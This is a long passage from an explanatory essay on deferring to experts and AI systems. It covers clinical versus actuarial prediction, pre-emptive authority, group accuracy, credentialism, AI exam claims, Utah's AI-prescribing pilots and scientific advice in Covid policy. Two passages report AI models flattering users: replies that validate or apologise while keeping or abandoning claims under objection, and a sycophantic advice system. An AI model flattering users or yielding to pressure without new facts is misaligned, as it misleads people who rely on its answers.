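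Some clinicians said they wanted to change behaviour, not merely predict it. Grove and Meehl replied that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help. That is correct, and it also applies to ministers choosing a policy. But a good record of predicting what happens to patients under the treatment they received is weaker evidence of an ability to predict what would have happened under a different one.

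They also rejected the objection that each case is unique. Every epidemic is unique, they pointed out, yet the general principles of epidemiology still apply. A patient considering surgery would rightly be annoyed by a doctor who refused to give the death rate because no two patients are alike. The real difficulty is choosing which past cases to count. Meehl gave the example of his own chance of dying within a year, which started at the rate for white men aged 75, rose because of his damaged heart valve, and fell because he walked five miles a day. An insurer has records of enough 75-year-olds to make such adjustments, but a minister facing a new virus may have records of only two or three comparable epidemics.

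Even perfect forecasts would leave the minister to weigh the outcomes against each other. Comparing experts with formulas can also involve value judgements. Burgess's psychiatrists were slightly better than the formula at spotting prisoners who would succeed and much worse at spotting those who would fail, so which method did better depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is. The evidence for deferring to a machine is therefore strong for estimates that somebody can check, weaker for the effects of untried policies, and almost absent for how to balance competing goals.

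### Letting another's answer replace one's own

When a machine has the better record, people still have to decide how much of their own thinking to set aside. Raz illustrated his idea of pre-emption with two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. Her decision is supposed to rest on both sides' arguments and then replace them. If each party went back to the arguments before deciding whether to comply, asking her would have been pointless.

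Raz thought such authority was normally justified if people would act better on the reasons they already had by following it than by deciding for themselves. He excluded matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. So even great accuracy would not by itself justify letting a machine pre-empt a voter's choice between parties.

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended pre-emption from actions to beliefs. If a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out for herself, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons. She still uses her own judgement to choose the authority.

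Lange traces the main argument for pre-emption to an authority's track record, and simple arithmetic shows its force. Suppose a woman answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and an AI does so 85% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. Over 100 questions, they will disagree on about 43. The AI will be right on 34 of those and she will be right on 9. If she always follows the AI, she gets 85 right. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, picked at random, she gets only 72 or 73.

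Weighing the AI's answer against her own would not help her either. The AI's answer is so much stronger as evidence that, if she weighed the two correctly, she would always choose it. Her own view should affect only her confidence, which should be about 89% when the two agree and 79% when they don't. That difference could matter to a minister who can postpone a decision, but her answer should still be the same as if she had simply adopted the AI's.

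Lange nevertheless rejects pre-emption for AI. He gives three objections that philosophers had already raised about human authorities, and he thinks each is a bigger problem for AI. The first is that an authority may have missed something the layperson knows. People who see an AI succeed repeatedly may assume it has already taken their information into account, and so never mention it.

His second objection is that people who have learned to trust a bad authority may lose any means of discovering the mistake if they set aside their own reasons. Lange argues that a human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, whereas an AI gives no comparable warning. This is truer of a program that labels X-rays than of a chatbot, which may express doubt or set out its steps, however unreliably. Human experts can also be confidently wrong.

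The third objection is that the user gives up her own grounds for a belief without gaining new ones. Lange's example is a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case mattered, and stops considering her own medical reasoning. A defender of pre-emption can reply that although this doctor understands less, more of her patients get the right diagnosis. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what the belief is for. A patient may want only the correct diagnosis, but a minister who has to defend a school closure in Parliament also needs to understand why it was right.

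Lange prefers the total evidence view, on which the user still defers to the AI by default but also considers her own reasons. If she has information that the AI probably lacks, she can provide it and ask again, or weigh it herself. Lange argues that this gives people a reason to stay in control based on accuracy rather than on rights or accountability. He also hopes that it would slow the loss of expertise. He concedes that few current AI systems warrant this kind of deference, and thinks some narrow medical imaging tools come closest.

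### A user who cannot tell good output from bad

Lange's account requires a good deal of the user. Its most attractive condition, that she should speak up when she knows something the AI has missed, has a long history in the debate over formulas. Meehl imagined an equation that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. A researcher who then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast should obviously ignore the equation.

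Experts who override a formula often believe they have found a broken leg, a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl used the record to show that they usually haven't. When an expert and a formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If the experts were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formulas overall, but they don't.

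Grove and Meehl noted as a qualification that experts sometimes disagree with a formula because they have deliberately overridden it for a special reason, and sometimes because they have weighed the ordinary facts badly. The deliberate overrides might help, but the mistakes in weighing might cancel out the benefit. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two. If the overrides did prove helpful, they would advise experts to depart from the formula only when the special reason was very clear. A hip cast qualifies because anyone can see it and everyone knows that it keeps people at home, but few facts about a prisoner or an epidemic are as visible and have such well-known effects.

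The woman who is right 60% of the time has the same problem. She and the AI disagree on 43 questions out of 100. She gains by overriding it only if she is right in more than half of the cases she picks. If she can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, she will in effect pick at random. Ten overrides would correct about two mistakes and introduce about eight, so she would do better never to override the AI.

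Lange's other grounds for holding back are easier to apply, but only with help. She could check whether a question lies within the AI's proven field if the developer or a regulator published its test results. To discover bias or repeated errors, she would need to see many cases and learn how they turned out. She could easily notice a conflict between authorities, but she would have to know whether they were equally reliable. Asking a second AI would help only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first.

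A layperson might also test an answer by objecting to it, but *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* suggests that this would tell her little. The researchers gave 14 models scripted objections, such as a claim that the answer was completely false, and collected 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, though they validated the user in 85%, for example by apologising or praising the objection. Most replies that explicitly apologised still kept the claim. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The objections contained no new facts, so an abandoned claim showed mainly how readily that model gave way. When users challenged health advice, the models referred them to an expert or some other outside source 57% of the time, so a layperson would again have to choose whom to believe.

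Lange's account therefore works for a doctor with a real chance of spotting the missed symptom. A user without such knowledge will either follow the AI anyway or do worse by overriding it, unless an institution checks the AI for her, which can be inexpensive. Grove and Meehl suggested that a clinic could test another clinic's formula by having a supervised clerk tally its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. A benefits office could do the same with an AI that predicts which claims contain errors, if somebody investigates a sample of claims regardless of what the AI predicts. A minister cannot test an AI's advice this way on a decision she makes once in her career, such as closing the nation's schools, because there are too few cases to tally.

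### What helps each person may harm the group

Groups make many public decisions, and in 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be far more reliable than its individual members. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, and each is right 60% of the time, with independent mistakes. On average, about 61 will vote correctly. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 people are mistaken, so it is right about 98% of the time.

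Now suppose they all follow an AI that is right 85% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises by 25 percentage points, but the group's falls by 13, because all 101 votes are wrong whenever the AI is wrong. By Zagzebski's test, no individual has made a mistake, since each is more likely to reach the truth by following the AI.

If four or five of the 101 people defer to the AI, the group becomes slightly more accurate, because the AI is a better judge and almost everyone else still votes independently. If 20 defer, the group's accuracy drops to about 90%, and if 51 defer, the AI decides every question.

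The result depends heavily on the assumption that people make independent mistakes. Suppose that on half of the questions all 101 people repeat what they read in the same newspaper, which is right 60% of the time. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but the group is right only about 79% of the time. The group would do better to follow the AI, which is more accurate once people share a source on a little more than a third of the questions. Real voters and officials have often read the same news or taken the same courses, so a comparison that treats them as independent overstates their accuracy as a group.

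Condorcet's arithmetic also works against a group whose members are right less than half the time. If each person is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the truth is counterintuitive, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. The forecasting contests showed a milder problem with relying on group size alone. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, whereas the team of the ten best bots almost tied with them.

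A more accurate AI can also reverse the result. If it is right 99% of the time, each of the 101 people gains 39 percentage points by following it, and the group gains one. A ministry would need a long run of checked answers to tell a 99% system from a 97% one, and only the 99% system would improve on 101 independent judges. The ministry is unlikely to have such a record for the effects of an untried policy.

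The group can combine the AI's answer with its own votes instead of ignoring the AI or obeying it. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the people's, its answer deserves about as much weight as four of their votes. Adding four votes for the AI's side to the 101 independent votes brings the group's accuracy to nearly 99%, even with the AI that is right only 85% of the time. Treating the AI as one reason among others therefore improves the group's answer, though it made no difference to the woman answering alone. For this to work, people must reach their own conclusions before they see the AI's, so a minister could have her advisers write down their estimates before anyone opens the machine's forecast.

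## Credentials, from degrees to exam scores for machines, from 1979

A credential lets people rely on an expert whose competence they can't judge themselves. A patient can't test a surgeon's knowledge of anatomy, but a medical board can, and the patient needs to know only that the surgeon passed. In Hardwig's terms, the certificate gives the patient a good reason to believe that the surgeon has good reasons for what she believes. This works if the board tests the right things and people remember what it tested. A surgeon's certificate doesn't show that she knows how a health service should split its money between operations and nursing homes, though ministers may listen to her more readily on that question because she has one. Credentialism means treating a degree, title or test result as sufficient proof of competence, or of a right to decide.

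### What degrees certify

The American sociologist Randall Collins attacked the link between degrees and competence in *The Credential Society* (1979). He used the phrase "myth of technocracy" for the usual view that employers were asking for more schooling because technology had made jobs harder. He relied on an estimate that the shift towards more skilled occupations accounted for only about 15% of the rise in American workers' education during the twentieth century. The rest had taken place within occupations, as when clerks with diplomas replaced clerks without them. He also cited studies in which better-educated employees were no more productive than their colleagues, and argued that people learned most of their skills at work.

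Collins argued that degrees mainly ration access to good jobs, which are scarce. A profession that can insist on a diploma keeps out much of the competition. Once many people hold that diploma, it no longer sets anyone apart, and employers ask for a higher one. Collins wanted to ban employers from requiring degrees. Under his proposal, future doctors would start as hospital orderlies and rise through an apprenticeship.

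The 15% estimate can't show that the work itself stayed the same. A nurse in 1970 gave drugs and ran machines that no nurse in 1920 had heard of, yet both count as the same occupation. Some exams also detect differences that matter. In 2014 John Norcini and colleagues compared the licensing exam scores of foreign-trained doctors in Pennsylvania with their hospital patients' outcomes. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, patients' risk of dying was about 4% lower. All of these doctors had passed, so the study could not measure how much harm the exam prevents by turning others away. The main reply to Collins is that a credential may be worth having where incompetence can kill, even if it shuts out some competent people.

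In *Diploma Democracy* (2017), a study of six Western European countries, Mark Bovens and Anchrit Wille found that a degree had in practice become close to a requirement for entering politics. More than 80% of members of parliament in Germany, France, Belgium and the Netherlands had been to university, while about 70% of Western European adults had no degree. In Angela Merkel's 2013 cabinet, nine of the fifteen ministers had doctorates. Graduates and non-graduates also tended to disagree about immigration and European integration, so a parliament of graduates may neglect what other citizens want.

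These figures describe who governs, but they are weak evidence that voters defer to degrees. Voters choose from the candidates parties put forward, and parties recruit heavily from their own staff and from professions that require a degree.

The Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel took the argument further in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), where he called credentialism "the last acceptable prejudice". He argued that governing well takes practical wisdom and a concern for the common good, and that elite universities do little to develop either. His favourite example is the British government of 1945. Its foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had left school at 11, and Aneurin Bevan, who founded the National Health Service, had left at 13, though the prime minister, Clement Attlee, had been to Oxford. Sandel also thought it insulting to tell people without degrees that they have only themselves to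 blame and that their opinions don't count.

Even Sandel proposed that the most selective universities screen out applicants who could not cope with the work before holding a lottery among the rest. Ministers are harder to screen. A finance minister who can't follow a budget will do damage, but a history degree doesn't show that she can follow one, and no exam could establish whether she gives the right weight to the interests of pensioners and schoolchildren when they conflict.

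### From the bar exam to "PhD-level"

AI companies have used human credentials to promote their products. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-4, had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Many American states use the exam to admit lawyers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400. The previous model had scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

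The percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4's bar exam score was unreliable. Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and that OpenAI cited no source for its own. An unofficial chart for the February exam in Illinois gives a figure near the 90th percentile, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 new ones. The median score is about 264 in February and 282 in July.

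Martínez compared the same score with three more suitable groups. He used a July chart for the first and official averages for the other two, for which he had to assume that scores follow a bell curve.

| Compared with | Overall percentile | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

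His abstract puts the overall score at the 48th percentile among those who passed. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted how the testers had graded the essays. Even so, a score of 298 was enough to pass in every state that used the exam. Only passing would have mattered for a human candidate, since the states admit anyone above the pass mark. The percentile was useful mainly for publicity, because it encouraged the public to rank GPT-4 against lawyers.

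Later claims compared AI with contest medallists and people with doctorates. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest's markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. The next month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using GPT-5 to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. No examiner had assessed that claim. A doctorate certifies years of original research in one narrow field, and no university awards one in every subject.

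Journalists have also described tests as PhD-level. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) uses the term for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from more than 1,000 specialists. Every question has a known answer that a marker can verify, such as the name of the mythical Jason's maternal great-grandfather. The best model scored 8.3% when the test came out in January 2025. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%, while human experts score about 90% in their own fields.

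Models have improved a great deal since then. On one of the six Japanese financial exams in *JFinBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got every question right, and its answers across the whole benchmark cost about 56 cents each. Other AI models graded part of the benchmark, but when a second AI judge regraded 128 answers from each model, no overall score moved by more than 1.7 points. AI has also done original research, which is much closer to what a doctorate certifies. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, mention a gold-medal performance at the world finals in university programming and a computer-checked formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. It is no longer reasonable to doubt that models can pass hard exams, but it is still unclear what a pass shows about a model's other abilities.

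### Why a pass shows less about a machine

The bar exam tests a few of the skills a lawyer needs. Examiners don't need to test whether a candidate can read a calendar or notice that a contract is missing a page, because a person who can write legal essays under time pressure can almost certainly do those things too. Examiners can also look back on decades of lawyers who passed and see how they performed.

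A model acquires its abilities differently, mostly by predicting text and then practising on problems that somebody can mark, so it may be able to write an essay but still misread a calendar. Employers also can't study the careers of similar earlier candidates, and the company may replace the model within months. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* calls it a fallacy of composition to take success on a narrow task as proof of broad competence. Its example is a model that detects pneumonia on chest scans. A hospital might assume that the model can also detect rarer diseases, although nothing in its record supports that.

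Exams that mark only the final answer can also hide faulty reasoning. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health found that an older OpenAI model, GPT-4V, often gave flawed reasons for correct answers to medical questions, according to MobiHealthNews' *Proposed legislation paves the way for AI to prescribe drugs*. Someone who picks the right diagnosis for the wrong reason is likely to misdiagnose a patient whose case is slightly different.

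Martínez adds that GPT-4 in effect took a closed-book exam with the book open, because it had absorbed so much text in training. That makes the comparison with other candidates unfair, but it matters less for the comparison with working lawyers, who routinely look things up. His other objections apply to human candidates too: the exam covers general law that may differ from the law of a given state, and legal work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions.

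Passing an exam is still some evidence of a model's general ability, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Kelly and colleagues at Google set out to measure how large the gaps in that ability are, using 544 questions that most people would find easy. For one question, a model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers ran each of 18 models several times.

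The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted a family only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants, those five averaged 85.8%. They could solve every family on some attempt, so their failures reflected inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. The weakest model could solve nearly every family at least once but was consistent on fewer than one in five.

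These figures overstate how often a model fails at ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved seeing, which matters less to a ministry that works mostly with text. But small failure rates add up. If an AI processes a benefits claim in 20 simple steps, with an independent 97% chance of getting each one right, it will get all 20 right on only 54% of claims. A clerk makes mistakes too, but an employer who has watched her work for a year knows roughly where she makes them.

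### Expert labels and visible reasoning

If credentials prompt deference, people should give more weight to advice with an expert's name on it. Experimenters have tested this by switching the labels on human and machine advice. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports that people trusted health information slightly less, by 0.15 points, when its label credited AI rather than human professionals. But they rated text by a language model above text by people. The model's text scored highest, at 3.92, when labelled as human, and 3.78 when labelled as AI. Text by people scored lowest, at 3.56, when labelled as AI.

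The results for financial advice were less clear. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), participants read advice in the style of an AI, an expert or an online community. One group saw correct labels, another saw none, and a third saw wrong ones, so some of the third group read AI-style advice labelled as an expert's. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports results for the same three labelling conditions. Without labels, people thought the AI-style advice came from a more knowledgeable source than the expert-style advice but was also more likely to mislead them. Neither correct nor wrong labels significantly changed how the two styles compared on trust or willingness to rely on the advice. However, the wrong-label group saw a mix of expert and other labels, so the experiment is a weak test of the expert label alone.

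These are all measures of what people say. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) warns that people's reported trust in a system may differ from how much they rely on it, and two experiments support this. Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse whichever label it carried.

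In the other experiment, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma from their own lives with an AI that tended to flatter them. Telling people that the system was sycophantic lowered their trust in its moral advice by 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, and had little influence on how far the advice swayed them. A plain notice that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect on what they thought of it. Labels that praise an AI may likewise do little to make people defer to it. But none of these experiments tested the kind of claim companies make, such as that an AI has passed the bar or has a PhD.

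Showing an AI's reasoning has a clearer effect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which compared different kinds of explanation, people who could not check the solution were more likely to accept an AI's answer, right or wrong, when they saw either the model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. Only a two-sided format that the researchers call dual explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Buchanan had hoped for a different effect in 1976, when he urged programmers to make their programs explain themselves.

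Knowing the subject offers some protection against following an AI's mistakes. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a study of skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay participants more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. It also cites an experiment in which explanations contradicted known medical facts and some participants concluded that the model must know something they didn't.

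AI could therefore more plausibly gain an expert's standing by showing its reasoning than by scoring well on exams. A minister who reads a page of fluent reasoning may think she has weighed the case herself when she has only found it persuasive. Somebody can still use Buchanan's test to tell the difference, by asking her what would have to be false for the conclusion to fail.

### A licence in stages

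Utah has tried a slower way of deciding how far to trust a medical AI. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments there with an app that examines photographs of a patient's face, asks about medical history and chooses a drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app can choose from eight creams and gels but can't prescribe pills. The state waived its rule that only a licensed professional may prescribe.

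The company's chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it had already tried the system on more than 10,000 cases. Utah still requires two physicians to approve every prescription in the first stage before it goes to a pharmacy, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. HealthDay puts this stage at 100 patients. To move on, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and must never miss a case that its rules require it to hand to a human, such as a pregnant patient. For about 400 more patients, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them. After that, they check at least 10% each month. Full review resumes after a severe adverse event.

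This resembles Collins's apprenticeship more than an exam. The AI shows what it can do in the actual job, with real patients, and a pass covers only that job. The state can also end the arrangement at any time.

In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that Doctronic told regulators its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company had reviewed those cases itself, and urgent care is a different task from renewals. The state still required physicians to check early renewals. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board objected in writing and strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. They complained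 that nobody had consulted them. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from its list. It also changed the threshold for lighter review from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of drugs. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

Staged review can miss rare errors. If an AI made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, reviewers would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients, and about a 39% chance among the first 500. That may be tolerable for low-risk drugs such as acne cream. Measuring agreement assumes the physicians are right, so an AI that was better than its reviewers would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. Such a test can hardly show more than that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another, which they did in the Doctronic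 pilot, according to slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

The physician Eric Bressman said that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to a non-human, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. The Utah Office of AI Policy denies that its agreements license AI companies to practise medicine or amount to an endorsement. But the slides list physician-style licensing among several long-term possibilities, with training that a federal agency evaluates and a "digital residency" that the state monitors. In January 2025, a Republican congressman introduced a bill that would have let AI count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs.

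For now, each Nolla prescription is issued under the name of a licensed supervising physician, who may never have seen the case, and patients keep the right to sue for malpractice. A pharmacist can tell from the name who will be held responsible for a mistake, but can no longer infer that a doctor chose the drug.

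## Who speaks for the science, from 1990

A licence shows that a specialist is competent, but a minister can't use it to decide which of two licensed specialists to believe. Scientific evidence alone doesn't settle the matter either, because someone has to choose the relevant studies, judge their quality and work out what they imply for a decision that nobody has faced before. Since 1990 scholars have argued about who should do this for governments. AI assistants now do something similar for anyone who types in a question.

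### Where advice turns into policy

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff studied the scientists who advised American regulators. She argued that the work does not divide as neatly as in the textbook account, where scientists measure a risk and officials decide what to do about it. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she gives the book's main insight, which is that no line between science and policy exists until people draw one while giving and taking advice.

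Jasanoff (1993) explains why in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*. A university researcher can wait for better data, but a regulator often has a legal deadline. The evidence may include unpublished studies and cross several disciplines, so a toxicologist and an epidemiologist can disagree in good faith about what counts as a properly controlled experiment. Interest groups have a lot to gain from attacking studies that go against them. Experts also disagree about whether it is worse to ban a harmless chemical or allow a harmful one, and this affects how they interpret uncertain data.

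She compared several ways of handling such disputes. In one case, doctors had reported severe allergic reactions and some deaths from sulfites, which stop food from discolouring. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) arranged for a panel of experts to review the risk, and the panel's draft recommended warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, food companies and researchers, the panel decided that labels would not protect sensitive people everywhere they ate, and recommended a ban on some uses, such as on fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA agreed and met no serious opposition. For the sweetener aspartame, the FDA had three scientists sit as judges and hear other scientists as witnesses. The judges brought the disagreements into the open, but they kept strictly to the science and gave the agency little help with its decision. They wanted more tests for brain tumours, but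 the FDA approved some uses without waiting for them.

Two cases can't show that negotiation generally works better than a trial, and a ban that nobody opposes may still be a mistake. But the sulfites panel plainly had to go beyond toxicology and consider how much protection a small group of people with asthma deserved, and how much everyone else should give up for it.

If advisers do this kind of work, people need to ask more than whose data are right. Jasanoff (2005) argues in *Judgment Under Siege* that politicians now ask experts for balanced opinions on matters outside anyone's exact discipline, so the public has to ask whose judgement to trust and why. She thought Americans worried too much about "good science" and too little about the committees that turn it into advice. *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* points out that people also compete over where to draw the line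 between science and policy, because whoever draws it influences who gets to interpret the evidence. In 2004 many scientists wanted more federal support for research on embryonic stem cells. President George W. Bush replied that ethics mattered as well as science, which made the issue one on which politicians have the last word.

The political scientist Roger Pielke wanted scientists to be open about when they were advocating a policy. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) argues that scientists can choose how to engage with politics and that the choice has consequences. In a later post with the same title, he describes four roles. On school closures, a pure scientist would only publish a study of how the virus spreads. A science arbiter would answer the minister's factual questions, such as how many infections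 closure would prevent. An issue advocate would urge her to close the schools, and an honest broker would set out all the options, including smaller classes and part-time attendance. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who wants the schools closed and says that the science requires it.

He also distinguished two kinds of political question. If a tornado is approaching, people in a hall mostly want the same thing, so information about its path will settle whether they go down to the basement. No amount of information will bring supporters and opponents of abortion to agree. A review in American Scientist (2008) objected that questions move between these two kinds as knowledge grows. Driving a car was once a private choice, but climate research has given other people a reason to care about it. The reviewer also thought that experts sometimes help by removing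 options. In 1984 a British commission proposed allowing experiments on human embryos only up to 14 days after fertilisation, which calmed a dispute that a full list of options might have prolonged.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks more options are always better, but it doesn't answer Pielke's complaint about disguise. The reviewer also wanted advisers to disclose how uncertain they were. Pielke himself doubts that one person can be an arbiter or an honest broker on a heated subject, because everyone has blind spots. He would give both jobs to committees, so a great deal would depend on who sits on them.

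### How an outsider can choose

Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in an expert as partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought laypeople could often do better, and listed five kinds of evidence they might use when two experts disagree: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree with each, and each expert's credentials, interests and biases, and past record.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a layperson, because she usually can't judge the technical premises. She may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, but a practised debater can also give the impression of answering them all. Experts' interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those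 with drug-company sponsors.

He thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence. An ordinary person can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must know something, even if her audience can't follow her methods. This test works well for astronomers but much less well for people who advise on once-in-a-century epidemics.

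Counting how many experts agree is the most tempting method and can be the most misleading. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. A listener who starts with no view either way should become 80% confident after hearing her. If a second, equally reliable expert reaches the same view independently, the listener's confidence should rise to 94%. But if he simply repeats whatever the first expert says, he would have agreed with her even if she had been wrong, so the listener should stay at 80%, even if a thousand others repeat her too. Another person's agreement adds evidence only if that person had some chance of noticing the first expert's mistake.

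In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an unjustified assumption. One reason for caution is that people choose whom to follow. If a careful person has picked one expert out of many, that choice is some evidence about the expert, even if the follower then agrees with everything the expert says.

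Goldman assumed that the listener knows who the experts are. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) asked how to decide who counts as an expert. Sociologists had shown that certified scientists did not have a monopoly on useful knowledge, but had given no reason to limit who did count. Collins and Evans proposed judging expertise by experience instead of certificates.

Their main example comes from Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, where rain brought down radioactive fallout from Chernobyl. The farmers knew how hill sheep behaved and how rainwater moved over the fells, and some had lived for decades beside the nuclear plant at Sellafield. Government scientists largely ignored them. In Collins and Evans's terms, the farmers had contributory expertise, meaning they knew enough to add to the science. The scientists lacked interactional expertise in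 farming, meaning they couldn't talk to the farmers well enough to learn from them.

Collins and Evans argue that, by the same test, scientists have no more standing than any other citizen in technical disputes outside their own specialism. These scientists may even be more certain than the specialists, because they hear only simplified accounts of the argument. Everyone keeps a citizen's right to a say in the political side of the decision.

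This theory is weakest at its first step, deciding which fields are relevant before asking who is an expert in them. Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about this choice beyond an appeal to how Western science works. It is easy to leave astrologers out of a discussion of radiation, but much harder to decide whether a group advising on an epidemic needs economists or headteachers.

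### Following the science in 2020

British ministers said throughout the early pandemic that they were following the science. In practice this meant SAGE, the emergency advisory group chaired by Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. Hallett describes its job as providing a single source of scientific and technical advice, limited to scientific matters and given as a consensus across disciplines. It did not make policy. SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists took part or contributed, although it had not been designed to do so much for so long.

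SAGE could therefore estimate how closing schools would affect infections, but it could not judge whether the effect was worth the lost lessons, and economics was outside its remit. Rishi Sunak, who was chancellor at the time, complained in 2022 that the government had given scientists too much power and had hardly discussed the trade-offs. If he was right, the fault lay mainly with ministers.

SAGE chose its members haphazardly. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), which reposts the inquiry's summary, says that SAGE recruited through existing networks and relied on people who could get away from their normal jobs. Nobody checked systematically that it had a broad enough range of expertise. The inquiry has since recommended open recruitment, according to *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025). SAGE could choose its members more carefully even if, as its defenders argued, nobody had proposed a convincing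 alternative to it.

Some advice had no clear owner. SAGE had a subgroup for behavioural science, but the government had decided that communicating with the public was an operational matter for officials. Downing Street and the Cabinet Office also had their own behavioural teams. Hallett found that the resulting advice was sometimes fragmented, and that nobody was properly accountable for advice such as the warning about "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions if these began too early. That warning, which sounded like a scientific finding, was an argument for delaying restrictions.

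In *SAGE advice and political decision-making*, Robert Evans (2021) tested the claim to have followed the science by comparing the minutes of SAGE's 18 meetings up to 23 March 2020 with what ministers said at ten press conferences and briefings. On 13 March SAGE advised that there was no scientific reason to delay social distancing. On 16 March a modelling study showed that the epidemic would overwhelm the health service unless the government changed its approach. The national lockdown came a week later. Evans concluded that ministers had access to much of what they needed to know about the limits of the evidence, and that the failure was mainly political.

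He also thought that both scientists and ministers had demanded too much certainty. A laboratory that reports 50 confirmed cases makes a modest claim that few people will dispute. A forecast that the virus will fill the hospitals within weeks is much more useful but depends on many more assumptions. By the time that forecast was as certain as the case count, it would have been too late to act on it. SAGE could not determine from the data how sure a government should be before it acts, because that depends on the harm from acting wrongly and the harm from waiting.

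Evans's verdict is a little too lenient on the scientists. The BBC reported that Vallance told the inquiry they had been wrong to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections. That was the plan until mid-March, so ministers who followed it exactly would have been acting on a mistake.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) criticised all four of the United Kingdom's governments for a response that was often "too little, too late". The inquiry found that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. In its reply, the UK government acknowledged a failure to turn scientific advice transparently and methodically into coherent policy.

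### The Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum

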